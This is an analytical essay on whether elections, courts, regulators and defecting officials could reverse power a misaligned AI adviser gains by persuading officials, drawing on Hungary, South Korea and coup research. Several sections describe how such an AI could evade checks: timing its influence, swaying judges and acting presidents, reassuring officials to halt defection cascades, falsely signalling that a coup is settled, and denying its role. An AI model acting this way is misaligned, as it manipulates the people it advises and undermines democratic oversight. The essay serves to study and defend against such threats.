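Magyar had spent two decades in and around Fidesz before breaking with it in early 2024, after a scandal over a presidential pardon. Hungary's electoral system heavily rewards the largest party, so he set out to become the only serious challenger, and smaller parties stood aside. Végh (2026), in *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy*, attributes Orbán's defeat to this strategy, a stagnating economy and visible corruption. Volunteers watched for vote-buying in poor villages. Independent news outlets survived on their readers' money, and people inside the police and the military trusted these outlets enough to bring them allegations of abuse. Folsz (2026), in *How Civil Society Defeated Orbán*, emphasizes the more than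 2,500 local groups, called Tisza Islands, that formed within eighteen months and gave Magyar's party a nationwide campaign.

Fidesz also refrained from large-scale fraud and harsher repression. Végh argues that either would have threatened the appearance of democracy that kept the government stable, and that the risk was especially great because the economy depended so heavily on investment. She doubts that other countries can easily repeat this combination of conditions.

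About two years passed between Magyar's break with Fidesz and the election. An opposition facing an AI-backed coalition might need as long to find a candidate and build a campaign, so an election after six months could come too early for it to win.

### What Hungary had undone by late 2026

The new government moved quickly. In June, parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office, including past terms, which in practice prevents Orbán's return, according to *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026), an analysis from OSW, a Warsaw research institute. Global Rift's *Can Hungary Undo Orbánism Without Copying It?* (2026) lists the main steps that followed. Parliament voted to abolish the Sovereignty Protection Office, which had broad powers to investigate journalists and civic groups. On July 13 it passed a constitutional amendment that ended President Tamás Sulyok's term and set a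 retirement age of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, removing the court's president, Péter Polt, an old ally of Orbán's. The EU has since released €4.2 billion in frozen funds.

Tisza could do all this because it had 141 seats, eight more than it needed to amend the constitution. Carothers (2026), in *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?*, considers this power unusual among countries trying to rebuild democracy. Poland's new government had no such majority after 2023. If Tisza had won nine fewer seats, Sulyok could have stayed in office and asked a court that Orbán's party had filled to review its laws.

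Much of the old system remains. In June, before the president's removal, Szelényi (2026) warned in *Orbán Is Gone, but His State Machine Remains* that many loyalists still held posts from which they could threaten reforms. Carothers expects the recovery of stolen public assets to be slow, partly because Fidesz had made much of its corruption legal. The EU's formal procedure over Hungary's breaches of EU values was still open in late November, when the EPP Group, the center-right group in the European Parliament, urged the EU to close it in *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary*.

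The speed has also drawn criticism. The July amendment capped service in parliament at twelve years, counting past terms, which affects Fidesz's long-serving members most. Global Rift notes that Tisza is rewriting the constitution with a two-thirds majority, as Orbán did. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, will consider questions about Sulyok's removal on December 11 and 12, according to Sereg (2026), in *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart*.

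Hungary therefore disproves only part of the idea that recovery is close to impossible after ten years. Its voters removed a leader after sixteen, but it is not yet clear whether the country will regain its former level of democracy, and V-Dem has yet to publish its scores for 2026. Under Orbán the opposition could still win an election after sixteen years, while Hitler made that impossible in under six months, so the number of years may matter less than whether the opposition can still win.

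### Why election years are dangerous for dictators

Even full dictatorships are more likely to break down when they hold elections. Wig, Nygård and Knutsen (2017), in *You'd think dictators would avoid elections. Here's why they don't*, examined 389 elections in 259 dictatorships between 1946 and 2008. Election years made up 22% of the years studied but contained half of the breakdowns, so a breakdown was about 3.5 times as likely in an election year as in another year. In their statistical models, the risk in an election year was about five times the risk two to five years after the most recent election. The effect persisted when they tried to account for dictators choosing convenient election dates.

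An election can help opponents remove a ruler even if he wins the official count, because everyone knows the date in advance and opponents can plan to act together. In 1986 the official count gave Ferdinand Marcos a narrow victory in the Philippines, and mass protests then forced him out. But a dictator who expects trouble can also prepare. Around Uganda's 2016 election, Yoweri Museveni's government blocked Twitter and Facebook and arrested the main opposition candidate, and Museveni stayed in power.

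Wig and colleagues also find some less clear-cut evidence that elections make dictatorships more durable in the long run, because the ruling party can use them to win over opponents and display its strength. An AI-backed coalition that survived one election might be harder to remove afterwards. A dictatorship's breakdown doesn't always lead to democracy either, since some of the threats that elections bring are coups.

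### The election calendar

None of this helps if the next election is too far away. Consider a country that votes every 48 months, where the coalition gains decisive influence at a random time. The next election is equally likely to fall at any point in the following 48 months, so the chance that it comes before a point of no return *T* months away is:

*T ÷ 48*

If elections are held every four years and the AI is equally likely to start gaining power at any point in that cycle, the chance of an election before the point of no return is 37.5% when that point comes after 18 months, and 12.5% when it comes after 6. Voters also have to find out about the problem before they vote. If this takes eight months, an election in the fifth month comes too early to help, so the chances fall further. More frequent elections raise the chances.

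| Point of no return | Election every 48 months | Every 48 months, and voters find out after 8 | Election every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12.5% | 0% | 25% |
| 18 months | 37.5% | 21% | 75% |
| 36 months | 75% | 58% | 100% |

The last column roughly describes the US House of Representatives. Winning the House would let the opposition block laws and conduct investigations, but the president would remain in office.

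The winners also have to take office in time. Magyar became prime minister four weeks after the election, but a new American president waits about eleven. A delay of eleven weeks would lower the 37.5% to about 32%.

The coalition's starting time probably isn't random, however. New ministers tend to choose their staff and tools in their first months, so an AI may gain much of its influence then. A misaligned AI that could choose when to act would also have good reason to choose this period. If the coalition gains decisive influence a month after an election, the next election is 47 months away, after all three points in the table. Many parliamentary systems allow early elections, but usually only if the government or a majority of legislators wants one, and the coalition may control both.

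Even if an election comes in time, the coalition may win it. If it lost one election in eight, as the leaders Corrales and Stokes studied did, its chance of losing one before a point of no return at 18 months would be just under 5%. If it lost half its elections, the chance would be about 19%.

### Voters who see nothing to vote against

Hungarians knew what they were voting against. Political Capital argues that Orbán's system depended on continually showing that it had majority support, and that economic crises had weakened this majority until the government could no longer hide the discontent.

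An AI-backed coalition might not give voters such clear reasons to reject it. If the AI's advice is usually good, the economy may grow, and voters could reasonably re-elect the government several times. Those elections would be fair, but their results would provide almost no information about the AI.

An opposition party could make the AI an election issue, but it would need evidence. In Hungary, journalists could publish accounts from people who had witnessed abuses, whereas most members of an AI-backed coalition may have seen only sensible recommendations. Voters worried about rents might also find a campaign against the government's software odd.

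AI-made campaign material seems to be a smaller problem, at least on the Hungarian evidence. ODIHR's observers saw generative AI used in domestic disinformation and attacks on political opponents. Fidesz politicians posted twice as much on social media as Tisza's, but Tisza's candidates reached two to three times as many people. We can infer little from this about one-to-one conversations, in which AI models have out-persuaded skilled humans.

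### The same adviser on both sides

A voter who wants to remove the AI's influence may find that both candidates rely on the same AI model for advice. If three models were equally popular and parties chose independently, the opposition would have a one-in-three chance of using the government's model. If the government used a model with 70% of the market, the chance would be 70%.

The winner may also keep the AI adviser it inherits. If a new government that arrives with a different model does this half the time, the AI's influence would survive two-thirds of changes of government in the first case and 85% in the second.

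These assumptions matter as much as the timing of elections. The coalition has a 19% chance of losing an election before an 18-month point of no return. If the AI's influence survives two-thirds of such defeats, the chance that an election removes that influence in time is only about 6%, or under 3% with the more dominant model. All of the figures on market shares and adoption are invented, but the calculation shows how a country could change its government without removing the AI's influence.

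Term limits have the same weakness. Corrales and Stokes observe that López Obrador accepted his limit partly because his handpicked successor would take over. No term limit applies to an AI adviser, which can go on to serve the successor. A successor can still defy expectations, as Rafael Correa's did in Ecuador in 2017 by beginning to restore democracy.

Orbán's loyalists are the nearest human parallel to an AI adviser that stays in place after an election. Tisza could at least identify them, and Magyar knew the system from the inside. An AI adviser may hold no official post that parliament could abolish. In one respect it should be easier to remove than a judge, because a minister can cancel a software contract without a two-thirds majority. But she would first need to suspect the adviser, and she might ask it whether her suspicion was reasonable.

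### Elections that survive on paper

In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described how American elections could continue while having less and less influence. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates, and they could increasingly leave this work to biased AI systems run by large technology companies. These candidates would approve of what the companies were doing. They would compete to offer voters the most generous state handouts, and voters would accept this because they were getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs would settle foreign policy and decide what to invest in.

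Hadshar argues, as *Gradual Disempowerment* does, that people lose leverage once institutions no longer need their work, and she adds that governments may stop needing their taxes too. She also doubts that checks and balances developed over centuries, at human speed, will carry over to much faster AI systems. She worries mainly about a human elite, but a misaligned AI that screened candidates could narrow voters' choices in the same way.

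Past unfair elections are evidence against the strongest version of this argument. Orbán lost even though he had most of the media and the state's resources behind him. His opponent won with a party less than two years old, so he didn't need an established party to nominate him. A party's AI might reject every candidate who questioned its advice, but one of them could still run for another party.

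But the leaders in that record still needed other people. Végh says Orbán had to keep up the appearance of democracy. Folsz thinks Tisza's methods work best where elections are unfair but still winnable, and less well where the government resorts to bans, fraud or harsh repression. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies and used machines instead of clerks and police would have less to lose by taking such measures.

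Past elections are therefore a better guide to the early period, when the coalition still needs people to cooperate. Hadshar said she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI never advanced beyond its level at the time. The record also offers much more evidence on whether leaders lose power than on whether decisions change when new leaders take the same advice as the old ones.

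Hadshar proposes giving legislators, judges and investigative journalists access to the most advanced AI, so that the executive isn't the only branch with it. Opposition parties could also benefit if they had a trustworthy model long enough before the election to tell voters what they found.

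## Whether courts, legislatures and regulators could act in time

Courts, legislatures and regulators don't have to wait for an election, so they could in principle stop an AI-backed coalition long before voters could. South Korea's parliament reversed a declaration of martial law within hours in December 2024. But President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared it on live television, and a court would have much less evidence of what an AI adviser had done.

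### South Korea's response to martial law

At 10:27 p.m. on December 3, 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, which suspended political activity and restricted the press. Soldiers and police blockaded the National Assembly, but 190 of its 300 members got in and voted unanimously to end martial law.

| Step | Date | Time since the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament votes to end martial law | December 4, 2024 | 2½ hours |
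| Yoon and his cabinet lift it | December 4, 2024 | 6 hours |
| Parliament impeaches Yoon, which suspends him | December 14, 2024 | 11 days |
| Constitutional Court removes him | April 4, 2025 | 4 months |
| Trial court sentences him to life for insurrection | February 19, 2026 | 14½ months |
| Supreme Court issues its first final verdict | July 9, 2026 | 19 months |
| Ruling due on his insurrection appeal | January 26, 2027 | Almost 26 months |

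The impeachment nearly failed. Most of Yoon's party boycotted a first vote on December 7. A week later, 204 members voted to impeach him, four more than the required two-thirds. The opposition held 192 seats, so at least 12 members of his party must have voted for impeachment. The Constitutional Court then held 11 hearings and questioned 16 witnesses. It took 111 days, the longest it had ever spent on an impeachment, according to Korea Pro.

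The criminal courts have been much slower. Kim (2026) reports in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* that a seven-year sentence became final in July 2026 for offenses that included violating cabinet members' right to deliberate and using security forces to resist arrest. The Seoul High Court set January 26, 2027, for its ruling on his insurrection appeal, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026). On December 4, 2026, the same court cut another sentence from 30 years to 23, for sending drones into North Korea to provoke it and create a pretext for martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). These verdicts may deter the next president, but they came long after Yoon lost his powers, on the eleventh day after he declared martial law.

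### Why it was so fast

Almost everything the court needed to know was public by the morning after President Yoon declared martial law. *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* (Won, 2025) explains that the judges accepted all five grounds for removing him: he had declared martial law without a national emergency or the required procedures, sent troops to keep lawmakers out of parliament, banned political activity by decree, had the election commission searched without a warrant, and tried to track former Supreme Court justices. The constitution also requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of parliament demands it, and the opposition had that majority.

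The six hours also leave out the preparation. According to prosecutors, Yoon had discussed martial law with his defense minister and senior officers about ten times since March 2024. Opposition politicians warned of it publicly in September, and the president's office called the claim groundless. Neither parliament nor the courts stopped the plan then. Counting from March, it took about nine months for the check to take effect. An AI-backed coalition whose members don't know they belong to one might never do anything as conspicuous as sending soldiers to parliament.

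Even with a case this clear, South Korea's Constitutional Court was vulnerable. Three of its nine seats were empty when parliament impeached Yoon, and removing a president takes six votes, so any one of the remaining judges could have saved him. The acting president, Han Duck-soo, refused to fill the seats until the parties agreed on the candidates. Four justices later concluded that this refusal was unconstitutional, according to JURIST's *South Korea Constitutional Court reinstates impeached prime minister Han as acting president* (2025). Han's replacement filled two of the seats, but two other judges were due to retire two weeks after the verdict on Yoon. An AI adviser might therefore not need to persuade any judge if it could persuade an acting president that someone in a temporary post should not make lasting appointments.

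### The usual record

South Korea has used impeachment successfully more often than most countries. Hong notes in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* that Yoon's was the third presidential impeachment since 1987 and the second that the court upheld. Corrales and Stokes found that elsewhere, leaders who erode democracy mostly leave office because they lose elections or reach term limits.

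An impeachment can also move quickly and still fail for lack of votes. In January 2021, the US House of Representatives impeached Donald Trump one week after the attack on the Capitol. A month later, 57 senators voted to convict him, ten fewer than necessary. An AI protecting a president would need only 34 senators, whereas passing a contested law usually takes 279 people (218 representatives, 60 senators and the president). A coalition could therefore lose its ability to pass laws and still protect the president from conviction.

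V-Dem concludes from a review of earlier research that legislatures can do very little once democratic decline is under way, while strong courts make a breakdown less likely. *Effective Strategies to Resist Democratic Backsliding* (2025) similarly finds that courts are best able to stop abuses of power directly. But how well courts, legislatures and civil servants resist depends on how firmly the ruling party controls the legislature. A party with a large enough majority can change the laws that judges apply or who the judges are.

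In *Democracy's "Near Misses"*, Ginsburg and Huq (2018) study three countries that nearly lost their democracies and give much of the credit for preserving them to unelected judges and officials and to party elites. One was Colombia in 2010, where the Constitutional Court struck down a law calling a referendum on a third term for President Álvaro Uribe. The ruling came less than six months after Congress passed the law and three months before the election. Nobody had to sue, because Colombia's constitution requires the court to review such laws.

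### What separated survival from breakdown

In *Democracy in Trouble*, Williamson, Akor and Edgell examine why some democracies survive decline. They started with 75 completed episodes of decline in democracies, ten of which democracy survived. After excluding coups, very short episodes and two other cases that did not fit, they had five survivors. They paired each with the most similar breakdown, judged by when the decline began and how democratic the country was at the time. They matched India under Indira Gandhi in the 1970s with Sri Lanka, Ecuador with Turkey, and Bulgaria with India's later decline. They compared both South Korea before Yoon and Slovenia with Hungary.

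The leaders used much the same methods in both groups, usually starting with the media and civil society. Courts lost some independence everywhere except South Korea, so intact courts can't explain why democracy survived in the other four countries. In all five surviving democracies, the leaders made serious mistakes. Corruption or economic mismanagement led to protests, and the leaders then overestimated their popularity and underestimated the institutions that could stop them. Indira Gandhi called an election in 1977 that she expected to win, and lost her own seat.

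Parliamentary majorities mattered too. Orbán had the votes to rewrite Hungary's constitution. South Korea's presidents had only slim majorities, and Slovenia's Janez Janša never had a majority. When a corruption scandal hit South Korea's Park Geun-hye in 2016, members of her own party voted to impeach her, and courts that were still independent removed and convicted her.

Williamson and colleagues call their conclusions tentative because they rest on nine episodes. Mistakes are easier to see afterwards, because almost any leader who loses power must have misjudged something. India only narrowly counts as a survivor, since Indira Gandhi ruled by decree for 21 months.

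If democracies often survive because leaders blunder, a competent AI adviser could make survival less likely. It might have warned Indira Gandhi that she was unpopular, or told Yoon Suk Yeol that lawmakers could reach parliament in time to vote down martial law. But leaders sometimes ignore good advice. Yoon's defense minister and intelligence chief both opposed martial law when he raised it over dinner in March 2024, and he later replaced the minister.

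### Why courts can rarely reach persuasion

Giving a minister advice is legal, even when the advice is bad or the adviser has an agenda. To challenge it in court, someone usually has to show that the advice harmed them and that a court order would help. If an AI persuaded a minister to back a law that speeds up permits for data centers, neighbors who objected would sue over noise or water, and the court would not consider the AI's influence on the minister.

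Causation would be especially hard to prove. Suppose ministers approve 60% of data-center proposals without an AI's advice and 75% with it, and the advice never talks anyone out of an approval. The chance that the advice caused any particular approval is then:

*(75 − 60) ÷ 75 = 20%*

Civil courts commonly require proof that something is more likely than not, so every claim that the AI caused a particular approval would fail. Yet the AI would have produced about 30 extra approvals over 200 proposals, and its influence could be obvious in the totals.

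In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and five social media users alleged that federal officials had pressured platforms into deleting posts. The US Supreme Court ruled in June 2024 that none of them could seek an order against the officials, because they had not shown that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, caused the deletions. Those plaintiffs at least knew which officials had contacted the platforms, whereas a citizen who suspects an AI adviser of swaying officials would first need its transcripts, which governments seldom release.

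Existing law covers only some of the ways an AI could gain power by persuasion. The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025, but only if it seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A persuasive memo full of accurate facts would probably be legal. English courts can also overturn a minister's decision if the minister let someone else make it. In 1970, a court did so because a housing minister had refused a planning application simply because the agriculture minister objected. A minister who approved everything her AI recommended might break this rule, but one who overruled it once a month could say she was using her own judgment.

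Courts do better when advice leads directly to an unlawful act. In August 2019, Boris Johnson advised the Queen to suspend the British parliament for five weeks. The UK Supreme Court ruled 27 days later that the advice was unlawful, and parliament met the next day. The judges did not have to decide Johnson's motive, because there was no good reason for stopping parliament from doing its work. They could presumably have ruled just as fast if an AI had suggested the suspension.

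### Interim orders and final rulings

A judge can issue an interim order within days to keep things as they are while a case continues. On January 28, 2017, one day after Donald Trump barred travelers from seven mainly Muslim countries, a judge stopped the government from deporting people who had already arrived. Another judge suspended most of the ban nationwide within a week. The Supreme Court made the final ruling 17 months after the ban began, upholding a revised version.

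An interim order may conflict with the final ruling, so judges ask for evidence before granting one. A claimant usually has to show a good chance of winning and harm that a later ruling couldn't repair. Interim orders are therefore easiest to get against sudden, visible acts. Even then, the harm can be done before the case ends, as it was when the US Institute of Peace lost its staff. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, the first order against federal officials came 14 months after the lawsuit began, and the Supreme Court suspended it three months later.

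Courts have punished deceptive persuasion, but very slowly. Former South Korean president Yoon made two false statements about his contacts with a lawyer and a shaman during his election campaign, in December 2021 and January 2022. Xinhua's *S. Korean ex-President Yoon faces possible election invalidation after suspended sentence upheld* (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld his conviction on November 4, 2026, almost five years later. If the verdict becomes final, it will retroactively invalidate his 2022 election, and his party will have to repay 39.7 billion won in campaign expenses. Jung (2026), in *Yoon loses appeal in election law case*, reports that his lawyers plan to appeal to the Supreme Court. His immunity as president caused part of the delay. But the case was simple, because the statements were recorded and a law specifically prohibited them. Yoon had served more than two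 and a half years as president before parliament suspended him.

A ruling can also push a leader to consolidate power faster. In June 1975, after a four-year case, an Indian court convicted Indira Gandhi of corrupt practices in her 1971 campaign and barred her from office for six years. Two weeks later, her government declared a state of emergency and began arresting the opposition. Parliament then changed the election law retroactively, and the Supreme Court overturned her conviction before the end of the year. An AI-backed coalition that saw a dangerous case coming could use the years before a ruling to prepare.

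### Judges who use AI

Judges may be getting advice from the same systems. In July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued an interim order that misquoted the law and named the wrong parties. He withdrew it and later explained that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft it. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew an opinion that summer after an intern had used ChatGPT. Lawyers in both cases noticed the errors because they could compare the text with the record. They would have had more trouble noticing the slant in an accurate summary that made one side's best argument sound slightly weaker.

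Judge Wingate's order was the kind of urgent ruling that opponents of a fast-moving coalition would need, and clerks have the most reason to let an AI write the first draft when a ruling is urgent. Courts could reduce the risk by banning the use of AI in cases about AI, or by using a different supplier's model for those cases. They would also have to stop clerks from using their usual model on their phones.

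### Withdrawing the model

An AI-backed coalition has a weakness that human coalitions don't, because a regulator can order a company to withdraw the coalition's AI adviser. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require the company to reduce serious risks or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Companies that refuse face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

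The European Commission can look at what a model does across many conversations, so it doesn't have to prove that an AI changed a particular minister's mind. An EU code of practice lists harmful manipulation, including of important decision-makers, among the risks AI companies should assess. However, the AI Act exempts systems used only for defense or national security, so it might not cover a defense ministry's AI adviser. A recall also can't reach every copy of a model that people have already downloaded.

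The law sets no overall deadline for this process. The Commission's response to AI agents that broke out of test environments at OpenAI gives an early indication of its speed. OpenAI understood the incident in July 2026. By mid-October, according to The Next Web, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. On that schedule, it would take about five months to open an investigation, even though the companies disclosed the incidents themselves.

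Cases under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggest how long it could take to get a model withdrawn. The European Commission opened an investigation of the social network X in December 2023 and issued its first fine two years later. But in April 2024, the Commission threatened to suspend a TikTok feature that paid people to watch videos, and TikTok voluntarily withdrew it in the EU two days later. A cooperative supplier might therefore withdraw a model within days, while one that fought could keep it in use for a year or two.

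National regulators can sometimes act faster. On March 30, 2023, ten days after a data leak, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data through ChatGPT, and OpenAI took the service offline there. OpenAI restored it four weeks later, after making changes. The authority did not issue its final decision, a €15 million fine, until December 2024. A four-week shutdown would hardly weaken a coalition that an AI had built by persuasion, because the effects of persuasion take months to fade.

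The United States has no comparable law yet. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compared three proposals before Congress, none of which had passed by December 4, 2026. All three would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before companies release an advanced model. This would help only if testing detected the misalignment before the AI had any influence. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which means mid-2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027.

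### Who would use these powers

A minister could also cancel the contract for her AI adviser without a new law. Like a regulator's powers, this power works only if the person who holds it wants to use it. If the head of a national AI agency also relies on the adviser, she may sincerely believe that complaints about it are unfounded. She could ask for another study, and nobody could easily distinguish that from ordinary caution.

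The European Commission has an advantage here because it doesn't answer to any single national government. If an AI had persuaded most of the French cabinet, the Commission could still investigate the company behind it. A panel of independent scientists can also formally alert the Commission to a dangerous model. But the Commission decides how to respond, and its staff would probably also use a model popular enough to advise a whole cabinet, so it could persuade them too.

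Letting many people start a review, or making it automatic as in Colombia, may help more. In France, any 60 of the 577 members of the National Assembly can send a new law to the Constitutional Council before it takes effect. They don't have to prove injury, and the Council has to decide within a month. An AI could persuade 500 members and still face a challenge from the other 77. But the Council can only strike down a law that violates the constitution, and a law that speeds up permits for data centers probably doesn't.

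## Whether officials, police and soldiers would defect in time

Defection is potentially the fastest way to reverse power won by persuasion, because a soldier or civil servant can stop cooperating with an AI-backed coalition without waiting for an election or proving anything in court. In August 1991, the Soviet defense minister, interior minister and head of the KGB tried to seize power and gave up after about 55 hours, largely because they expected soldiers to disobey them. But defection can also take a long time to start. East Germany's communist government lasted forty years before it collapsed within weeks.

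### Why officers watch one another

The political scientist Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power*, studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed. He argues that the outcome depends mostly on which side officers expect to win, and less on which side has more troops or popular support. Few officers want to fight their own army, and none want to be on the losing side. This makes a coup a coordination game, which Singh defines as a situation in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*).

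Suppose a colonel dislikes a coup but believes most other units have joined it. Resisting could get his soldiers killed for nothing, so he goes along, and the next colonel sees one more unit on the plotters' side. Plotters can therefore win by convincing everyone that they already have. This is why they seize television stations and announce that they have succeeded, as Singh explained in On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*. They may also call the senior generals together and declare that everyone in the room supports the coup. If nobody objects, each general takes the others' silence for agreement.

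Senior officers are the most likely to succeed in a coup, because other officers already expect people to obey them. *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup* gives Singh's success rates as almost 70% for coups led by the top ranks, just over 40% for the middle ranks and under 30% for the lowest.

In the Soviet case, the plotters confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home on August 18, and the radio announced at 5:57 the next morning that a committee had taken over. The committee sent tanks into Moscow, but it let Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, reach the parliament building. Around 1 p.m. he climbed onto a tank and called the committee's orders illegal. At a press conference that evening, the acting president's hands shook. Some tank crews went over to Yeltsin, and tens of thousands of people gathered to protect parliament. Shortly after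 1 p.m. on August 21, the plotters fled Moscow.

*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017) summarizes Singh's explanation of why the 1991 Soviet coup failed. The plotters had far more force than Yeltsin, but his side spread false reports that soldiers were deserting the plotters in great numbers. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey, and they called off an attack on parliament at the last moment.

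Orbach finds the theory useful but thinks Singh neglects ideology and civilians. Seven of the eight coups Singh examined most closely took place in Ghana. In Germany in July 1944, officers who plotted against Hitler kept assuring others that the whole army had joined them, but nobody believed this once it was clear that Hitler was alive. In Japan in 1936, a rebellion that some generals had favored was doomed once the emperor ordered them to crush it. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters seized a major television station, as Singh would have advised, but President Erdoğan addressed the country through a phone and crowds surrounded the tanks.

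An AI-backed coalition would usually start with an advantage over plotters, because it already governs. Soldiers and officials expect one another to obey a lawful government, so its opponents have to change those expectations.

### Hidden dissent

Expectations can change very suddenly if people have been hiding their opinions. The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, models a person who must publicly support either the government or the opposition. Each side rewards its supporters more as it grows, while pretending to hold an opinion makes her uncomfortable. Let *x* be how strongly she privately prefers the opposition, from 0 to 1, and *S* the share of people she expects to support it. If the rewards and the discomfort both change at the same steady rate, she joins the opposition when:

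*x + S > 1*

An official with an *x* of 0.8 stays loyal in public until she expects 20% of the others to defect. If every official were like her, they would all support the government while they expected 19% to defect, but all would abandon it once they expected 21%. An observer who counted the government's supporters the day before they defected could not tell that it was in danger.

Kuran's evidence from Iran shows how well dissent can stay hidden. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fell, a CIA study found his position very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would put down the unrest. That December, Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired the following April.

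In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran applied the theory to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. On October 9, 1989, about 70,000 people demonstrated in Leipzig. No group had organized them, and the authorities did not attempt a crackdown, according to *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. Historians disagree about how much the crowds mattered. Stephen Kotkin thinks the communist establishment brought down its own system, though The New York Review of Books criticizes his account. He compares East Germany to a Ponzi scheme that collapsed in a bank run, but a bank run is also a coordination game, since each saver withdraws money because others might.

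The theory predicts that revolutions will keep surprising people, so no one can use it to forecast when one will happen. It also depends on people who privately disagree with the government, and a coalition built by persuasion may have few of them. If its members sincerely think the AI's advice is good, they have little private opposition, and a small shock will not lead them to oppose the government openly. Someone would first have to give them a reason to object, most likely by revealing what the AI has been doing.

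### How an adviser could stop a cascade

Once some members object, small differences between them can decide how many leave. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square who might riot. Each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must join before he does. One person's threshold is 0, another's is 1, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, and the person with a threshold of 1 joins him. Those two bring in the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

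If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person breaks a window but nobody is willing to be second, so the riot ends with one rioter. The two crowds are almost identical, yet a newspaper would describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

If the 100 people are officials deciding whether to abandon a coalition, an AI adviser could stop all of them by reassuring one. It might tell the second official that the first resigned over a personal grievance, or persuade her to wait a week for an internal review. A human leader could say the same things but would have to guess who needed to hear them, whereas officials may well confide to their AI adviser the doubts they hide from colleagues.

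Most real groups probably have more than one person at each threshold, meaning the number of others who must defect before that person will. Suppose two officials have a threshold of 0, two have a threshold of 1, and so on up to 49. The first two defect on their own, which makes four more ready to follow. If the AI persuades those four to stay, the cascade ends. If it fails and they defect too, it has to persuade eight, then 16, then 32 as each group leaves. A human leader who can meet five people a day would fall behind when the group reached eight, while an AI could talk to all 32 at once.

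Reassurance may work less well in large groups, because people don't act exactly on their thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, added a little randomness to simulated groups, so that members sometimes acted too early or too late. In groups of 100, this raised the share of cascades that reached nearly everyone from about a quarter to all of them. They spread to everyone within 25 rounds, because whenever a gap in the thresholds stalled a cascade, someone eventually acted early by chance and restarted it. Groups of 1,000 needed only ten rounds, but groups of ten remained unpredictable even after 100 rounds. This suggests that an AI could hold a cabinet together by calming two or three ministers, but would have to keep reassuring a whole army or civil service. The simulations leave out anyone who deliberately creates new gaps, as an AI adviser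 could.

An AI could also mislead everyone at the same time. In one scenario from Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, most of a country's military personnel rely on the same AI for strategic advice. A few officers hack it and make it tell all its users that a coup has broad support and is already settled. These messages would serve the same purpose as the captured television station in Singh's account. A misaligned AI could do this without being hacked, and could also tell officers that nobody else was thinking of leaving a coalition.

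The AI's opponents would have the advantage of being able to address every official at once. An AI adviser speaks to each official in private, so none of them can be sure what the others have heard. Singh told On the Media that broadcasts matter because they create common knowledge, meaning everyone knows that everyone else has heard the news. If a minister read out her AI's messages on the evening news, every official would know that the others had seen it too. In the stalled crowd of 100, the broadcast would need to bring out only one more person. The two defectors would then bring out the two people with a threshold of 2, and everybody else would follow.

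The minister should probably use her own name. Singh thinks the Turkish plotters lost credibility by having a newsreader deliver an anonymous statement, because a general would be unlikely to risk showing his face unless he expected to win. A coalition could also easily dismiss anonymous transcripts as AI forgeries.

### What people do when they learn the truth

Most members of an AI-backed coalition never agreed to serve an AI, so some would probably leave as soon as they believed they were serving one. Leaving is also safer for them than for a plotter, because a legislator, for example, can ask for different advice and change her vote without confessing to anything. Others would stay because of their jobs, their reputations or shared guilt, which could hold a coalition together even after someone switched off its AI. Some would not believe they were serving an AI, especially if they asked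 the AI and it convincingly denied it.

The closest human precedent may be Günter Guillaume, an East German spy who worked as a personal aide to the West German chancellor Willy Brandt. West German counterintelligence suspected Guillaume for about a year before police arrested him on April 24, 1974, and Brandt had agreed to keep him on while it gathered evidence. Brandt resigned twelve days after the arrest, although other troubles also weighed on him. Detection therefore took far longer than the response. The response hardly changed the government's course, since Brandt's coalition stayed in office under a new chancellor and largely kept his policy of better relations with the East. That may have been reasonable, because Guillaume mainly passed on secrets and there is little sign that he shaped the policy.

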